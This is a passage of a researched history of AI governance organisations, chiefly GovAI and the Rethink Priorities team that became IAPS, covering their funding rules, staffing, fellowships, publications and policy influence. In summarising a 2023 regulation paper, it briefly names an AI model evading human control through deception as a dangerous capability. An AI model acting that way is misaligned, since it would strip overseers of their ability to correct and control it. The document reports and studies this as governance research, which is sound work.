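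GovAI had not yet settled its rules, but Anderljung listed some that it was likely to adopt. No single sector (industry, policy or academia) would hold a majority on the board. Anyone with a clear conflict of interest over a job candidate or a piece of research, such as a ranking of AI laboratories by how responsibly they behaved, would stay out of the decision. He also expected that most of GovAI's collaborators would work for other employers and that GovAI would not manage them closely. That would limit Dafoe's influence over them, though they would have their own employers' interests to consider.

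Whether the first advisory board met the rule on majorities depends on whether OpenAI's directors count as industry. Dafoe was the only member employed by an AI company, but including the directors would give industry three of the five seats.

GovAI published its rules on conflicts of interest when it relaunched, and invited others to comment. Under a later version, people with a moderate or strong conflict would have to withdraw from the decision. Those with a strong conflict would also have to keep their opinions to themselves, so as not to influence the people still deciding. Garfinkel, who had no post at DeepMind, had final authority within the organisation. By then Dafoe chaired the advisory board, whose recommendations GovAI had committed to follow even though they were not yet binding.

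These rules were better than nothing, and the second went further than simple recusal. They would work well for a discrete decision, such as whether to publish a ranking that included DeepMind. They were less suited to the slower influence ofer had in mind, where researchers choose one topic over another because they know what their founder's employer would like. Nobody formally makes that kind of decision, so it is hard to withdraw from it. The rules also did not define a moderate or a strong conflict, or appoint anyone to distinguish between them.

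GovAI's funding policy raised a similar problem. In 2021 GovAI said that it did not currently accept funding from private companies and would refuse any donation that it believed might compromise its work. In reply, ofer wanted a firm ban, because even the hope of a future donation could affect what researchers wrote. ofer also suggested that the whole board should have to approve money from outside effective altruism. It was unclear whether "private" covered companies listed on a stock exchange. The later version removed that ambiguity by referring to "for-profit organisations", but it kept the word "currently".

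The ban also depended only on what kind of organisation a donor was. It would have blocked a donation from the newly founded AI company Anthropic, but it allowed donations from non-profits that had invested in Anthropic. One of GovAI's early funders, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, had made such an investment, as the EA Newsletter reported in the same July issue that carried GovAI's news. There is no sign that this investment affected GovAI's research.

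In January 2022 ofer asked about a donor named in the annual report. GovAI removed the name and replied that the donor wished to remain anonymous, a request that was not in the original grant letter. It added that the donor was a non-profit with funding from outside the AI industry. This was partly reassuring, but readers could no longer check it for themselves. A few months earlier ofer had praised GovAI for being open about its funders and had urged it to make that openness a formal policy.

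## GovAI's staff, research and readers after leaving Oxford

When GovAI relaunched in October 2021, its core team was Ben Garfinkel and eight colleagues, with Dafoe advising from DeepMind. By May 2024, GovAI had 25 people, according to its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). The two counts may use different definitions.

| Group | October 2021 | May 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core researchers, including Garfinkel | 8 | 8 |
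| Research scholars on one-year posts | 0 | 9 |
| Operations and other non-research staff | 1 | 8 |

GovAI still had eight core researchers, as three of the original eight had left and three others had joined. One of the newcomers, Lennart Heim, had since moved to RAND, an American research organisation, but stayed on the list as an adjunct. GovAI also counted some academics it did not employ. These were apparently the economist Anton Korinek and the political scientist Robert Trager, who had also been on the 2021 list. Almost all the growth was in visiting researchers and in the people who recruited and supported them.

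GovAI's later figures, which count full-time staff including visitors, rise from about 20 at the start of 2024 to 30 at the end of that year (GovAI's *Annual Report 2024*, 2025) and 40 at the end of 2025 (GovAI's next annual report, 2026). In November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed 60 people, 32 of whom had jobs other than research, such as recruitment, legal work and running the fellowships.

As it became independent, GovAI also had to hire people to do administrative work that larger institutions had done for it. Its operations team more than doubled in 2024, partly to take over work from Effective Ventures, the sponsor it was then leaving.

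GovAI could probably grow only because it was independent. FHI, still under the faculty's freeze, was shrinking. But independence does not explain why GovAI grew so fast after 2023, because similar organisations were growing too. The Institute for Law & AI, a smaller non-profit, grew from 20 to 28 staff during 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). That 40% rise was slightly larger than GovAI's in the same year.

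### Fellows and research scholars

GovAI's main training programme is its seasonal fellowship, which gives people new to the field three months of supervised research, seminars and introductions. It began with four fellows and very little structure, on about the same scale as the team's 2019 fellowship at Oxford. Emma Bluemke, the research manager, added regular question sessions, career advice and some practical policy work.

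| Year | Fellows | Applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 12 | |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | 36 (37 planned) | 9,700 |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 |
| 2026 | about 100 planned | |

The number of fellows in 2025 is uncertain. Garfinkel's introduction to that year's report gives 74, while the section on training gives 81, which fits the 125% increase over 2024 given in the same section.

The changes in the two columns probably have different causes. Applications rose more than fourteenfold between 2023 and 2024, more than two years after GovAI left Oxford, so the move can hardly be the reason. LawAI's applications rose similarly a year later, from 638 to 6,089. Both organisations evidently benefited from a surge of interest in AI, though they may also have advertised more widely.

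The number of fellowship places depended on whether GovAI could raise money, hire supervisors and find desks. FHI had cancelled its summer research programme in 2021, while GovAI took 12 fellows the next year, mostly before ChatGPT came out. GovAI's independence therefore helps to explain how many places it offered, while public interest in AI helps to explain how many people applied.

People with more experience could spend a year at GovAI as research scholars, working on their own projects. GovAI hosted 13 research scholars between the start of 2023 and the spring of 2024. One scholar from the first cohort went on to lead a team at Demos, a British think tank, another to run a major programme at RAND, and a third to found an organisation for dialogue between American and Chinese researchers.

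Heim went through every stage in about two years. He arrived as a winter fellow with limited experience, became a research scholar and then a staff researcher, and left to lead work on technical governance at RAND. He worked on compute governance, the use of control over AI chips and data centres as a means of AI policy. This was a good choice of subject because the American government was tightening its export controls on chips at the time. GovAI called him "an advertisement for our talent development efforts", which is fair, though he is also the most favourable example it could have picked.

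The broader evidence on the fellowship is weaker. In a 2024 survey, alumni estimated on average that it had advanced their careers by a year and raised their future impact by 50%. People are not good at judging what would have happened otherwise, and they tend to favour programmes that chose them. A later and more useful figure is that about 60% of alumni had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. But GovAI accepted fewer than one applicant in 200 in 2024 and 2025, and many of those it chose would presumably have found such jobs anyway.

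### The policy team

GovAI announced a policy team on 1 August 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. Markus Anderljung led it from the San Francisco Bay Area. The other two members were Heim and Jonas Schuett, a lawyer who specialised in how companies govern themselves and who now publishes as Jonas Freund.

In the announcement, Anderljung wrote that the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do "in the next few years". Much of GovAI's research at Oxford had dealt with how to think about AI and international politics. The new team would turn that thinking into recommendations for the American, British and EU governments and for AI companies. It would do some advising and advocacy itself but rely heavily on other organisations for this work.

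GovAI planned to start with three subjects:

- **Compute governance.** Could governments use control over computing power to monitor what AI developers can do, restrict access to some capabilities, or pick out systems that need closer scrutiny?
- **Corporate governance.** How should a leading AI company manage risk, what should its board oversee, and how should it design an ethics board?
- **Regulation.** Which rules adopted now would help with more advanced systems later, and should they apply to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products?

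The team also planned to work in different ways. It might start from a desirable outcome, such as an effective international treaty, and reason backwards to what someone should do today. Or it might imagine an event, such as the American government spending on AI as it did on the Apollo programme, and ask how to prepare for it.

By that date, GovAI had committed people to policy work, before governments became keenly interested in it. Anderljung had already said in 2021 that the shift to policy work was under way at Oxford, and in 2022 he also spent time on loan to the UK Cabinet Office. After becoming independent, GovAI added a dedicated policy team with a leader in California, and it could hire members without presenting them to a philosophy faculty's appointment panel. The team lasted about two years as a separate unit. In 2024 GovAI put Anderljung in charge of all its research and reorganised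 that research by subject, so that policy work was no longer one team's job.

### Publications before and after

GovAI's lists of its own work allow a closer comparison. One covers 2021 and the other January 2023 to March 2024.

| Type of work | Main intended readers | 2021 | January 2023 to March 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers and reports | Researchers, officials, AI companies | 24 | 37 |
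| Formal policy advice | Government bodies and legislators | No such category | 7 |
| Blog posts | Effective altruists in 2021, a policy audience later | 3 | 10 |
| Opinion articles | General and foreign-policy readers | 2, each based on a paper | 5 |
| Talks, courses, podcasts and videos | Students and the public | 7 | Not listed |

The second list covers 15 months. On an annual basis, the number of papers rose from 24 to about 30, a modest increase for a much larger organisation. The annual rate for formal advice was between five and six pieces, so the longer period cannot explain the change in formal advice.

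GovAI's intended readership changed more than the types of paper it published. Judging by titles and summaries, about seven of the 24 papers from 2021 advise a government or AI developers, on a generous count. About 22 of the 37 papers in the later list do, split evenly between governments and companies. The sorting is rough, since a paper on auditing AI models might interest a regulator as much as a company, but any reasonable sorting would show the increase.

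Some of the 2021 papers had no direct connection with AI. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*, for instance, used a survey experiment to study how states judge one another's determination. In the later list, only *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* has a title that is not plainly about AI or computing. The outlets where GovAI's researchers wrote for non-specialists also changed. In 2021 GovAI listed three posts on the EA Forum, as well as articles in the *Washington Post* and *Financial Times*. By 2023 its researchers were writing for *Foreign Affairs*, *Foreign Policy* and the legal site *Lawfare*.

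The 2021 list is mostly Oxford work. At least 16 of the 24 papers are dated July 2021 or earlier, months before the relaunch, and researchers must have begun many of the others there too. This makes the list a good baseline, but the comparison with later papers also reflects a change of people. Dafoe co-wrote 13 of the 24 papers, and when he moved to DeepMind, he took a large part of GovAI's work on international relations with him. In the later period, Schuett was first author of six of the 37 papers, most of them on how AI companies should manage risk or how the law should define it.

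The rise from no formal advice to seven pieces also overstates the change. GovAI had already advised the European Commission while at Oxford, though its 2021 list had no heading for such work. Governments were also asking for more advice. Six of the seven pieces went to American bodies, and at least four of these six pieces were responses to public requests for comment from the White House science office and two Commerce Department agencies. Anyone could reply to such requests, but there were far fewer of them in 2021.

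GovAI was already interested in policy when it left Oxford, and the people it hired afterwards made policy its main work. Demand for advice grew after ChatGPT was released, so they had many more chances to give it.

### The case for regulating frontier AI

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a joint effort, was the best-known paper of this period. It set out why governments should regulate the most capable AI models and how they might begin. It defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Examples of such capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception.

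Anderljung and colleagues did not think that any model in use in mid-2023 had such capabilities. They used the word "could" in the definition because nobody could reliably predict which model would be the first, and some precautions are useful only if a developer takes them before finding out. They therefore wanted regulators to assume that the next generation might qualify. They left out narrow systems, such as a model built only to find toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted laws would suit those systems better.

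They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would struggle. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them before release. It is hard to stop people from misusing a widely used model. Models can also spread quickly, for example when a developer publishes one online, which lets users get around the safeguards. A regulator who waits for evidence of harm may therefore be too late to control the model.

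The proposed system had three parts. Experts and other interested groups would write safety standards and update them often. To keep regulators informed, developers would have to register and report what they were building, with protection for whistleblowers. Finally, someone would have to enforce the standards. The paper said voluntary certification might help but would probably not be enough. It also discussed giving a supervisory authority power to penalise companies, or requiring a licence to release a frontier model and possibly to develop one.

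They also suggested a minimum set of standards. A developer would assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, use the results to decide how to release it, and repeat the assessment if new information emerged.

The definition was the weakest part, and Anderljung and colleagues admitted it was too imprecise for a law. They suggested starting with models trained using more than some very large amount of computing power. Computing power is easy to measure but is only a proxy for danger, and they noted that better data and algorithms could produce an equally capable model with less of it. They also acknowledged that regulation might stifle innovation.

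Only four of the 24 authors gave GovAI as an affiliation. Others worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which the proposals would have regulated. Three of the six lead authors, Joslyn Barnhart, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, had been at GovAI before moving to AI companies. They brought knowledge of how companies build models, and their involvement made the proposals harder to dismiss as impractical. But large companies can obtain a licence more easily than small ones, so the companies' staff had a stake in the proposals. According to the paper, its authors did not necessarily endorse every claim, and their employers had not endorsed it.

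### What experts wanted AI companies to do

Two months earlier, GovAI had published *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey of experts on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 92 people invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They rated up to 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

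A majority of respondents agreed with 49 of the 50 statements. On average, 85.2% agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices each had 98% support, including assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, commissioning outside audits and having people try to make a model misbehave.

Respondents were least keen on companies notifying one another of their plans (a mean of 0.4), avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6) and examining one another's work (0.7). All three would require a company to slow down or share information with a competitor. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues gave one of these measures, avoiding large jumps in capability, as an example of a stricter standard that frontier models might need.

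Staff of AI companies agreed most with the statements, with a mean of 1.54, against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. This is partly to be expected, because Schuett and colleagues took some of the statements from what the companies already did or planned to do. The difference is also less certain than the reported significance level (p < 0.001) suggests. The size of the test statistics shows that the analysis pooled individual ratings instead of using one average per person, and ratings by the same person are not independent.

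The sample is a larger problem, because GovAI chose the experts for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and people who make a career of that subject probably favour safety measures more than other AI researchers do. The statements also did not mention trade-offs. Respondents could easily agree that a company should commission an audit without having to say how long it should delay a product to wait for one. The survey is good evidence that specialists broadly agreed on a list of sensible practices in 2023, but it gives little idea of what they would give up to get them.

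### Advice to governments and evidence of its use

In 2023 GovAI also temporarily lent staff to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government was then preparing the first global AI Safety Summit and setting up its AI Safety Institute, and had few specialists of its own. Ben Clifford, a GovAI research scholar, worked with the government on both projects. GovAI also wrote memos for officials and spoke at the summit.

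GovAI continued the secondments in 2024, sending people to the department and the institute, which has since been renamed the AI Security Institute. Two more people went to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. GovAI has not published how many people it lent to the British government or what they did there, so it is hard to say how much the secondments mattered. A university could also have lent staff, but FHI had few left in 2023.

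Most claims about GovAI's influence come from GovAI. It wrote that the survey's results "were shared widely among policymakers in the EU and UK", but that doesn't mean officials used them. It also said that a 2023 report on the risks of releasing powerful models openly was the basis for a forthcoming OECD report and came up in the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

GovAI said that witnesses had cited *Frontier AI Regulation* in testimony to both houses of Congress, and it linked to the testimony. It also mentioned a citation in the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The citation is real and the report is important, but Clifford was the report's project manager, so the citation came from a group with a tie to GovAI.

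In another case, US officials had the idea before GovAI's papers appeared. GovAI wrote that the US government was now exploring measures GovAI's researchers had studied, such as requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are. The official notice it linked to dates from January 2021, more than two years before the papers. The research may well still have helped officials work out the details.

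The spread of the term "frontier AI" is at most weak evidence of GovAI's influence. The British government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* in 2023. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a follow-up by GovAI researchers on how detailed such regulation should be, cites that document. GovAI had written of "frontier labs" as early as August 2022. But several of the paper's authors worked at AI companies that were also talking to the government, and any of them could have passed the term on.

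Appointments are better evidence because people outside GovAI make them. Anderljung became a vice-chair for drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act. Korinek gave evidence to a US Senate forum on AI and work. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, thanked Trager for "invaluable" advice and support.

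Even these do not belong to GovAI alone. The agency listed Trager first as co-director of an AI governance centre at Oxford, then as GovAI's lead on international governance. Korinek was a professor at the University of Virginia. Leung, who helped to found and lead GovAI, is now the prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. But she was not in the team that relaunched in 2021, and she worked at OpenAI before joining the government. Some of GovAI's influence since 2021 therefore comes from its years at Oxford.

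### People who left for AI companies

AI companies wanted GovAI's staff, as governments did. Anne le Roux, who had set up much of the new organisation, left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president. Bluemke, who had built up the fellowships, also went to Anthropic. GovAI named both among three notable departures in its report for 2023 and early 2024. Barnhart, GovAI's applied research lead at the relaunch, was at Google DeepMind by July 2023.

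Fellows and scholars have also gone to Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. GovAI counts such moves as successes, since its mission is to supply expertise to institutions that make decisions about AI, and companies make many of those decisions. A company that hires someone who has spent a year studying risk management may manage its risks better. But GovAI also studies these companies, and a researcher who hopes to work for one has a reason to soften criticism of it.

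In 2021, ofer raised the worry that GovAI would go easy on companies. Its publications since then give some evidence on this. Its researchers have repeatedly argued for regulating companies in its founder's industry. In 2024 they designed a rubric for grading companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which a company says what level of risk it will not accept and how it will stay below that level. In 2025 they criticised policies that would let a company relax its safeguards because a competitor had released a dangerous model. But GovAI's publication lists include no ranking of companies by name, even though it could have used its rubric to make one. Anderljung had given such a ranking as an example of work that might involve a conflict of interest.

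In 2024 and 2025, GovAI researchers also gave some AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks. In November 2024, GovAI and the AI Security Institute ran a conference on these frameworks for 100 people from companies, universities and civil society. Such work can improve a framework before it is final, which outside criticism seldom does, but it depends on the companies continuing to ask for it.

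### London, Washington and the work of 2025 and 2026

GovAI stayed in Oxford for more than three years after leaving the university. In April 2025 it moved its British office to King's Cross in London to be closer to policymakers and other organisations and to recruit from a larger pool. The new office had room for visitors and events. In November a government minister, Leung of the AI Security Institute, and researchers from Google DeepMind and Stanford spoke there about the two years since the first safety summit.

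GovAI spent comparatively little time on American policymakers in 2024, but it started its first fellowship in Washington in October 2025. It planned a permanent office there for 2026, as well as a part-time course on AI policy open to congressional and executive staff.

The research team grew from 11 to 17 during 2025 and covered a wider range of subjects. In one of the more ambitious projects, Luca Righetti tried to estimate risk from tests of an AI model's biological knowledge. He supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, which would mean about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reached similar central estimates, though all were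 very uncertain.

Righetti also worked on a study in which experts forecast when AI would reach certain capabilities relevant to biological attacks. Models had already passed thresholds that the experts did not expect them to reach until after 2030. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues treated such capabilities as a problem for the next generation of models, and by 2025 GovAI was trying to measure them.

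Other work was closer to ordinary economic policy, and an official could use it without holding any view about the long-term future of AI. Amelia Michael compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and found the totals similar. If that is right, American companies' interest in building in the Emirates must have some other cause, such as subsidies or a wish to avoid delays at home. Sam Manning and others ran a randomised trial of AI tools for legal work and found productivity gains of 34% to 140% on most tasks.

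GovAI described 2023, 2024 and 2025 each as its most productive year yet, but the number of papers it published each year stayed about the same. It listed 29 for 2024, excluding a duplicate, and 28 for 2025, close to the annual rate in 2023, although its full-time staff had doubled since the start of 2024. LawAI produced more than 30 publications in 2025 with a smaller staff. These counts do not reflect the length or quality of papers, or the private advice that made up a larger share of GovAI's work. But most of the extra staff evidently went into training, events and administration, or into larger projects.

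In 2026 GovAI planned to expand its research team by another 25–50% and to study new subjects, including military uses of AI and the automation of AI research itself. By November John Halstead, who had joined as a research scholar, was director of research, and Anderljung had become principal researcher. More of the staff were also coming from the fellowship. At least four of the fellows in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) were research scholars by then. Another former winter fellow, who had worked at the Foreign Office, went on to a fellowship at IAPS, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* (2026).

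## The AI governance team inside Rethink Priorities, to mid-2023

Rethink Priorities itself started inside another charity, Rethink Charity, which was its fiscal sponsor until 2020. Davis and Wildeford launched Rethink Priorities in 2018 as a six-month experiment with $12,500 of their own money. In 2020 it did not yet have an AI governance team. Its 16 staff spent 72% of their time that year on animal welfare and 8% on the long-term future, according to *Rethink Priorities 2020 Impact and 2021 Strategy* (Rethink Priorities, 2020).

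Unlike GovAI, which had started from an academic's research agenda, the team began because people outside the organisation asked for one. In its review of 2022, Rethink Priorities (2022) wrote that "key stakeholders" in effective altruism had requested new teams on AI governance and global health. The main stakeholder for AI was evidently Open Philanthropy, which in July 2021 contracted for research that it hoped would inform its grantmaking. Rethink Priorities started to build the team towards the end of that year. In its review of 2021, it said the team's main task for 2022 would be AI governance projects "on behalf of Open Philanthropy".

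The team grew quickly, and by November 2022 it had 12 people, counting fellows, contractors and a research assistant. Rethink Priorities as a whole had grown from 28 staff to 58 in a year, and spent 36% of its time on the long-term future, the same share as on animals.

Michael Aird led the team with Amanda El-Dakhakhni. He had researched nuclear risk at Rethink Priorities and earlier worked at FHI, according to the Hear This Idea podcast page *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk* (2023). Ashwin Acharya, another senior figure, organised conferences for the field and later worked on US regulation. Wildeford oversaw the AI work as co-chief executive.

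Much of the early output was private, either because the team thought some of the information was dangerous to publish or because the work was a quick answer to one client's question and wasn't worth tidying up for other readers. Rethink Priorities said that, across all its departments, influencing Open Philanthropy was the route to impact it pursued most often in 2022, and a team has little need for a public reputation when its main reader already knows and trusts it.

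The team also tried to help other researchers in the field. In September 2022 it ran a retreat on AI strategy for about 35 researchers and practitioners. One member worked with GovAI on a platform where people in AI governance could find and share unpublished documents.

### The survey of intermediate goals

One of the team's larger projects was a survey that Open Philanthropy commissioned. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in AI governance, helped develop it. He had argued that the field lacked strategic clarity, because people who feared a catastrophe from AI could not easily tell which nearer-term achievements would make one less likely.

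Räuker and Aird (2023), in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, called such achievements intermediate goals. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less so than a particular project. Their example from global health was developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines, which is narrower than improving health but leaves open who should do what.

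In October and November 2022 they sent the survey to 229 people they had reason to think were knowledgeable, and 107 replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and suggested other goals. They also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and described their "theory of victory", meaning the main plan for how humanity could manage the arrival of transformative AI and get lasting good results.

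Räuker and Aird announced the survey in March 2023 but left the results out of the public post. Anyone could ask for a summary, and they expected to approve every request, but readers had to follow a policy on what they could share. This was a reasonable way to serve funders and researchers, but it was less suitable for officials, who generally need a document to cite. Two months later, GovAI publicly released the results of its survey of 51 experts about the practices of AI companies.

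A response rate of 47% is fairly good for a long questionnaire. But the sample came from people already working on or thinking about extreme risks from AI, so the survey could show only which goals they favoured, not whether those goals would work. It also dated quickly, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. One of the survey's authors later wrote that events since then had opened "various policy windows" and that new readers might notice "odd omissions". The author still thought it a good second-level introduction to the field and knew of two training programmes that had put it on their reading lists.

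### How large language models spread

Ben Cottier did most of his study of AI diffusion during a fellowship with the team. He wanted to know how the ability to build a powerful model passes from its first developer to everyone else. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022), he defined diffusion as the spread of trained models, datasets, algorithms and code through publication, replication, leaks or theft. He started with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, and did case studies of eight similar models.

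DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but published nothing about the model for another year. An openly available equivalent took about two years, arriving when Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. Cottier counted it as the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried, but its best model used only about a sixth of GPT-3's computing power and performed much worse.

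Copying was much cheaper than inventing, as Cottier's estimates show. The ranges are his 90% confidence intervals.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Computing cost including trial and error | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

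Better chips explain most of the difference. Meta used a newer Nvidia chip that could be up to six times as efficient as the one OpenAI had used, and seems to have kept its chips busier.

Even so, Cottier (2022) argued in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* that computing power was the main obstacle to catching up, followed by expertise. At first the technology spread through incremental research, in which developers modified known methods and kept the resulting models to themselves. After OPT-175B, open publication became the main route. Cottier also guessed that knowing about GPT-3 had sped up similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

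In *Implications of large language model diffusion for AI governance*, Cottier (2022) concluded that computing power was the most important input to limit, though data and algorithmic insights also mattered. He expected rising costs to make future models harder to replicate. He left the design of policies on computing power to others because researchers at GovAI, such as Anderljung and Carlier, had already covered them. Within months, compute governance was one of his team's main subjects.

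Cottier later corrected the basis for the two-year figure. He had treated OPT-175B as equal to GPT-3 because its accuracy was only about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks. In January 2023 he added a note that it was very likely much less capable overall, which would mean that a true equivalent took longer than two years to become openly available. He also acknowledged that he had relied on a single starting point. If his cases did not generalise, he expected his probabilities for his broader claims to move by about 20 percentage points on average.

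This careful work suited a funder deciding whether to support research on publication norms or on chips, but it would have been much too long for a congressional aide with an afternoon to prepare for a hearing.

### The change of direction in 2023

By June 2023 the team had 11 staff and had narrowed its work to four subjects. It had started work on most of them only that spring.

| Workstream | Researchers | Current work |
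| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute governance | 2 | The effect of American export controls on China's access to AI chips, including smuggling and domestic production; chip features that could restrict dangerous uses |
| China | 1 | Unofficial diplomacy on AI risk, and the prospects for safety agreements between countries |
| Practices of AI companies | 3 | Recommendations on safety culture, isolating AI systems from other networks, monitoring models after release and shutting them down safely |
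| US regulation | 3 | Advice to think tanks, technical organisations and government bodies |

The other two staff were presumably Aird and El-Dakhakhni. The three people working on company practices planned to publish a new recommendation every two to four weeks from mid-August. Each recommendation would have a cheap version that companies could adopt at once and more demanding versions to adopt if AI reached certain levels of risk.

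Aird set out what he thought the team should do differently from 2022. It should work more on governments and less on AI companies, and pay more attention to domestic regulation as well as national security. It should do less research on broad strategy, at least for some months, and more that bore directly on imminent decisions. It should also run shorter projects and split big reports into several small ones.

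His main reason was that governments and the public had become interested in AI faster than the team had expected. Major domestic legislation now looked more achievable. Events were also moving so fast that a long strategic study might be out of date by the time it was published. But he thought quicker work would have been a good idea anyway, and he called most of the changes small or moderate.

The turn towards policy had also begun before ChatGPT. By November 2022 the team was compiling a database of AI policies that the US government could adopt, studying ways to monitor AI chips, and looking for ways to get mainstream think tanks to work on the questions it cared about. The database went online in mid-2023 as AIPolicyIdeas.com. Rethink Priorities intended it to help people working on policy find promising and feasible ideas quickly. Around the same time, the team commented on the voluntary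 safety commitments that the White House had secured from leading AI companies.

Aird also wanted the team to advocate somewhat more for particular proposals, although working out which proposals were best would remain the larger task. To do more advocacy, the team would need a stronger "brand" and better connections with people who had influence over AI governance but did not already know the team well. The immediate plan for US regulation was to advise contacts who had the "mainstream credibility" to influence policy directly. The team evidently thought it did not yet have enough of that credibility itself.

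### What Rethink Priorities supplied

Rethink Priorities already had operations and communications departments, and managers who could supervise new researchers, so the team did not have to set up an organisation of its own.

Across Rethink Priorities, a new researcher cost about $174,000 a year, as Wildeford (2023) explained in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum in July. About $87,000 of this was salary, and $28,000 went on taxes, benefits, travel and equipment. The remaining $59,000, about a third of the total, paid for operations ($31,000) and management ($28,000). An independent team would have had to buy these services or hire people to provide them, as GovAI did.

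Rethink Priorities also tried to recruit widely. In March 2023, the AI team advertised for a research manager who could work remotely from most countries, and it encouraged applicants from many backgrounds. Applicants did not have to convince a panel of philosophers that their work was academic. Wildeford said the lack of university bureaucracy had let the organisation be "more agile and grow faster".

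### Whether a generalist host held the team back

The team grew from nothing to a dozen people in about a year. The published accounts contain no sign of anything like Oxford's freeze, and no mention of a hire, grant or research topic that Rethink Priorities refused. The team's department was not noticeably short of money in 2022. It was by mid-2023, but Aird wrote that the team had enough managers and operations staff to take on more researchers if someone would pay for them.

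That shortage had causes outside Rethink Priorities. The FTX Future Fund, a large grantmaker financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, closed when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. By the following summer, Wildeford thought work on AI risk in general was "surprisingly underfunded." Rethink Priorities also relied on a few donors, and it acknowledged in its five-year review of July 2023 that this limited the projects it could take on. The team would still have needed the same donors if it had left, so leaving would not have solved that problem.

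Almost all of this evidence comes from Rethink Priorities or from people working there at the time, who were often asking for donations. The harshest accounts of FHI's treatment came out after it had closed, and former members of the AI team might likewise have had complaints that they did not publish.

Rethink Priorities roughly doubled its staff in 2022, and it admitted that it wished it had built better systems for managing projects first. It also said it had sometimes spent too long on research when an earlier version would have had more effect. These problems could have slowed the AI team, though a new organisation growing as fast would probably have had them too.

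The stronger argument against Rethink Priorities as a host concerns its reputation. In the July session someone asked Wildeford why one organisation should study five such different subjects. "I agree this is confusing," he replied. He said that nobody knew which cause was most important, that donors often restricted their gifts to one cause, and that the teams could share staff and services. These are good reasons for running such an organisation, but outsiders could still find it confusing.

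Rethink Priorities had already met a version of this problem in its work on animals, its oldest field. It had several times declined offers of a review from Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors. Wildeford said this was partly out of concern about how that group's audience would see an organisation that did so much work in other areas. Research on shrimp might well put off people in Washington, just as donors interested in animals might be put off by research on AI.

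He also thought a university affiliation helped get research in front of policymakers. Rethink Priorities had avoided a university's paperwork but also lacked its prestige. The July review said the AI team was ready to engage policymakers in Washington, and listed the need "to communicate strategically" with new audiences as something the organisation had to watch.

The closest thing to an official explanation of the new name came after the change, in the comments on Rethink Priorities' summary of 2023. Asked why the AI staff no longer appeared on the website, Rethink Priorities (2023) replied that they were working under "a new banner that is better positioned" to have the impact it wanted. It did not say what was wrong with the old one. We can only infer that the team wanted a name that would mean more to policymakers, though this fits Aird's remarks about brand and Wildeford's about confusion.

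Another possible motive for a separate name was easier fundraising, though donors could already restrict a gift to the AI team. The name might also have distanced the team from effective altruism, whose reputation had suffered from its links with FTX, but this is only a guess.

It is harder to say how much the old name hurt the team. Most of its policy work was only a few months old, and nobody has described an official ignoring that work because of who published it. In June Aird wrote that decision-makers already wanted more work than the team could supply. The name may have limited whom the team could reach, but it was probably not the team's main constraint at that point.

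The team could also take a new name without fully leaving Rethink Priorities, which since July 2022 had run a programme that fiscally sponsored outside projects. The first was Epoch, a group the AI team had advised, which forecasts AI development. When the team became IAPS later in 2023, it kept Rethink Priorities as its sponsor, used the same operations department and answered to the same board.

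## The launch of IAPS and its work on US policy, 2023–2026

Rethink Priorities' AI governance team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in the autumn of 2023. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), published by the news site Semafor on 20 October, reported that IAPS had started publishing research in late September. Some reference pages get the founding date wrong, including Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, which gives 2024. IAPS had already published a long report on chip smuggling by early October 2023.

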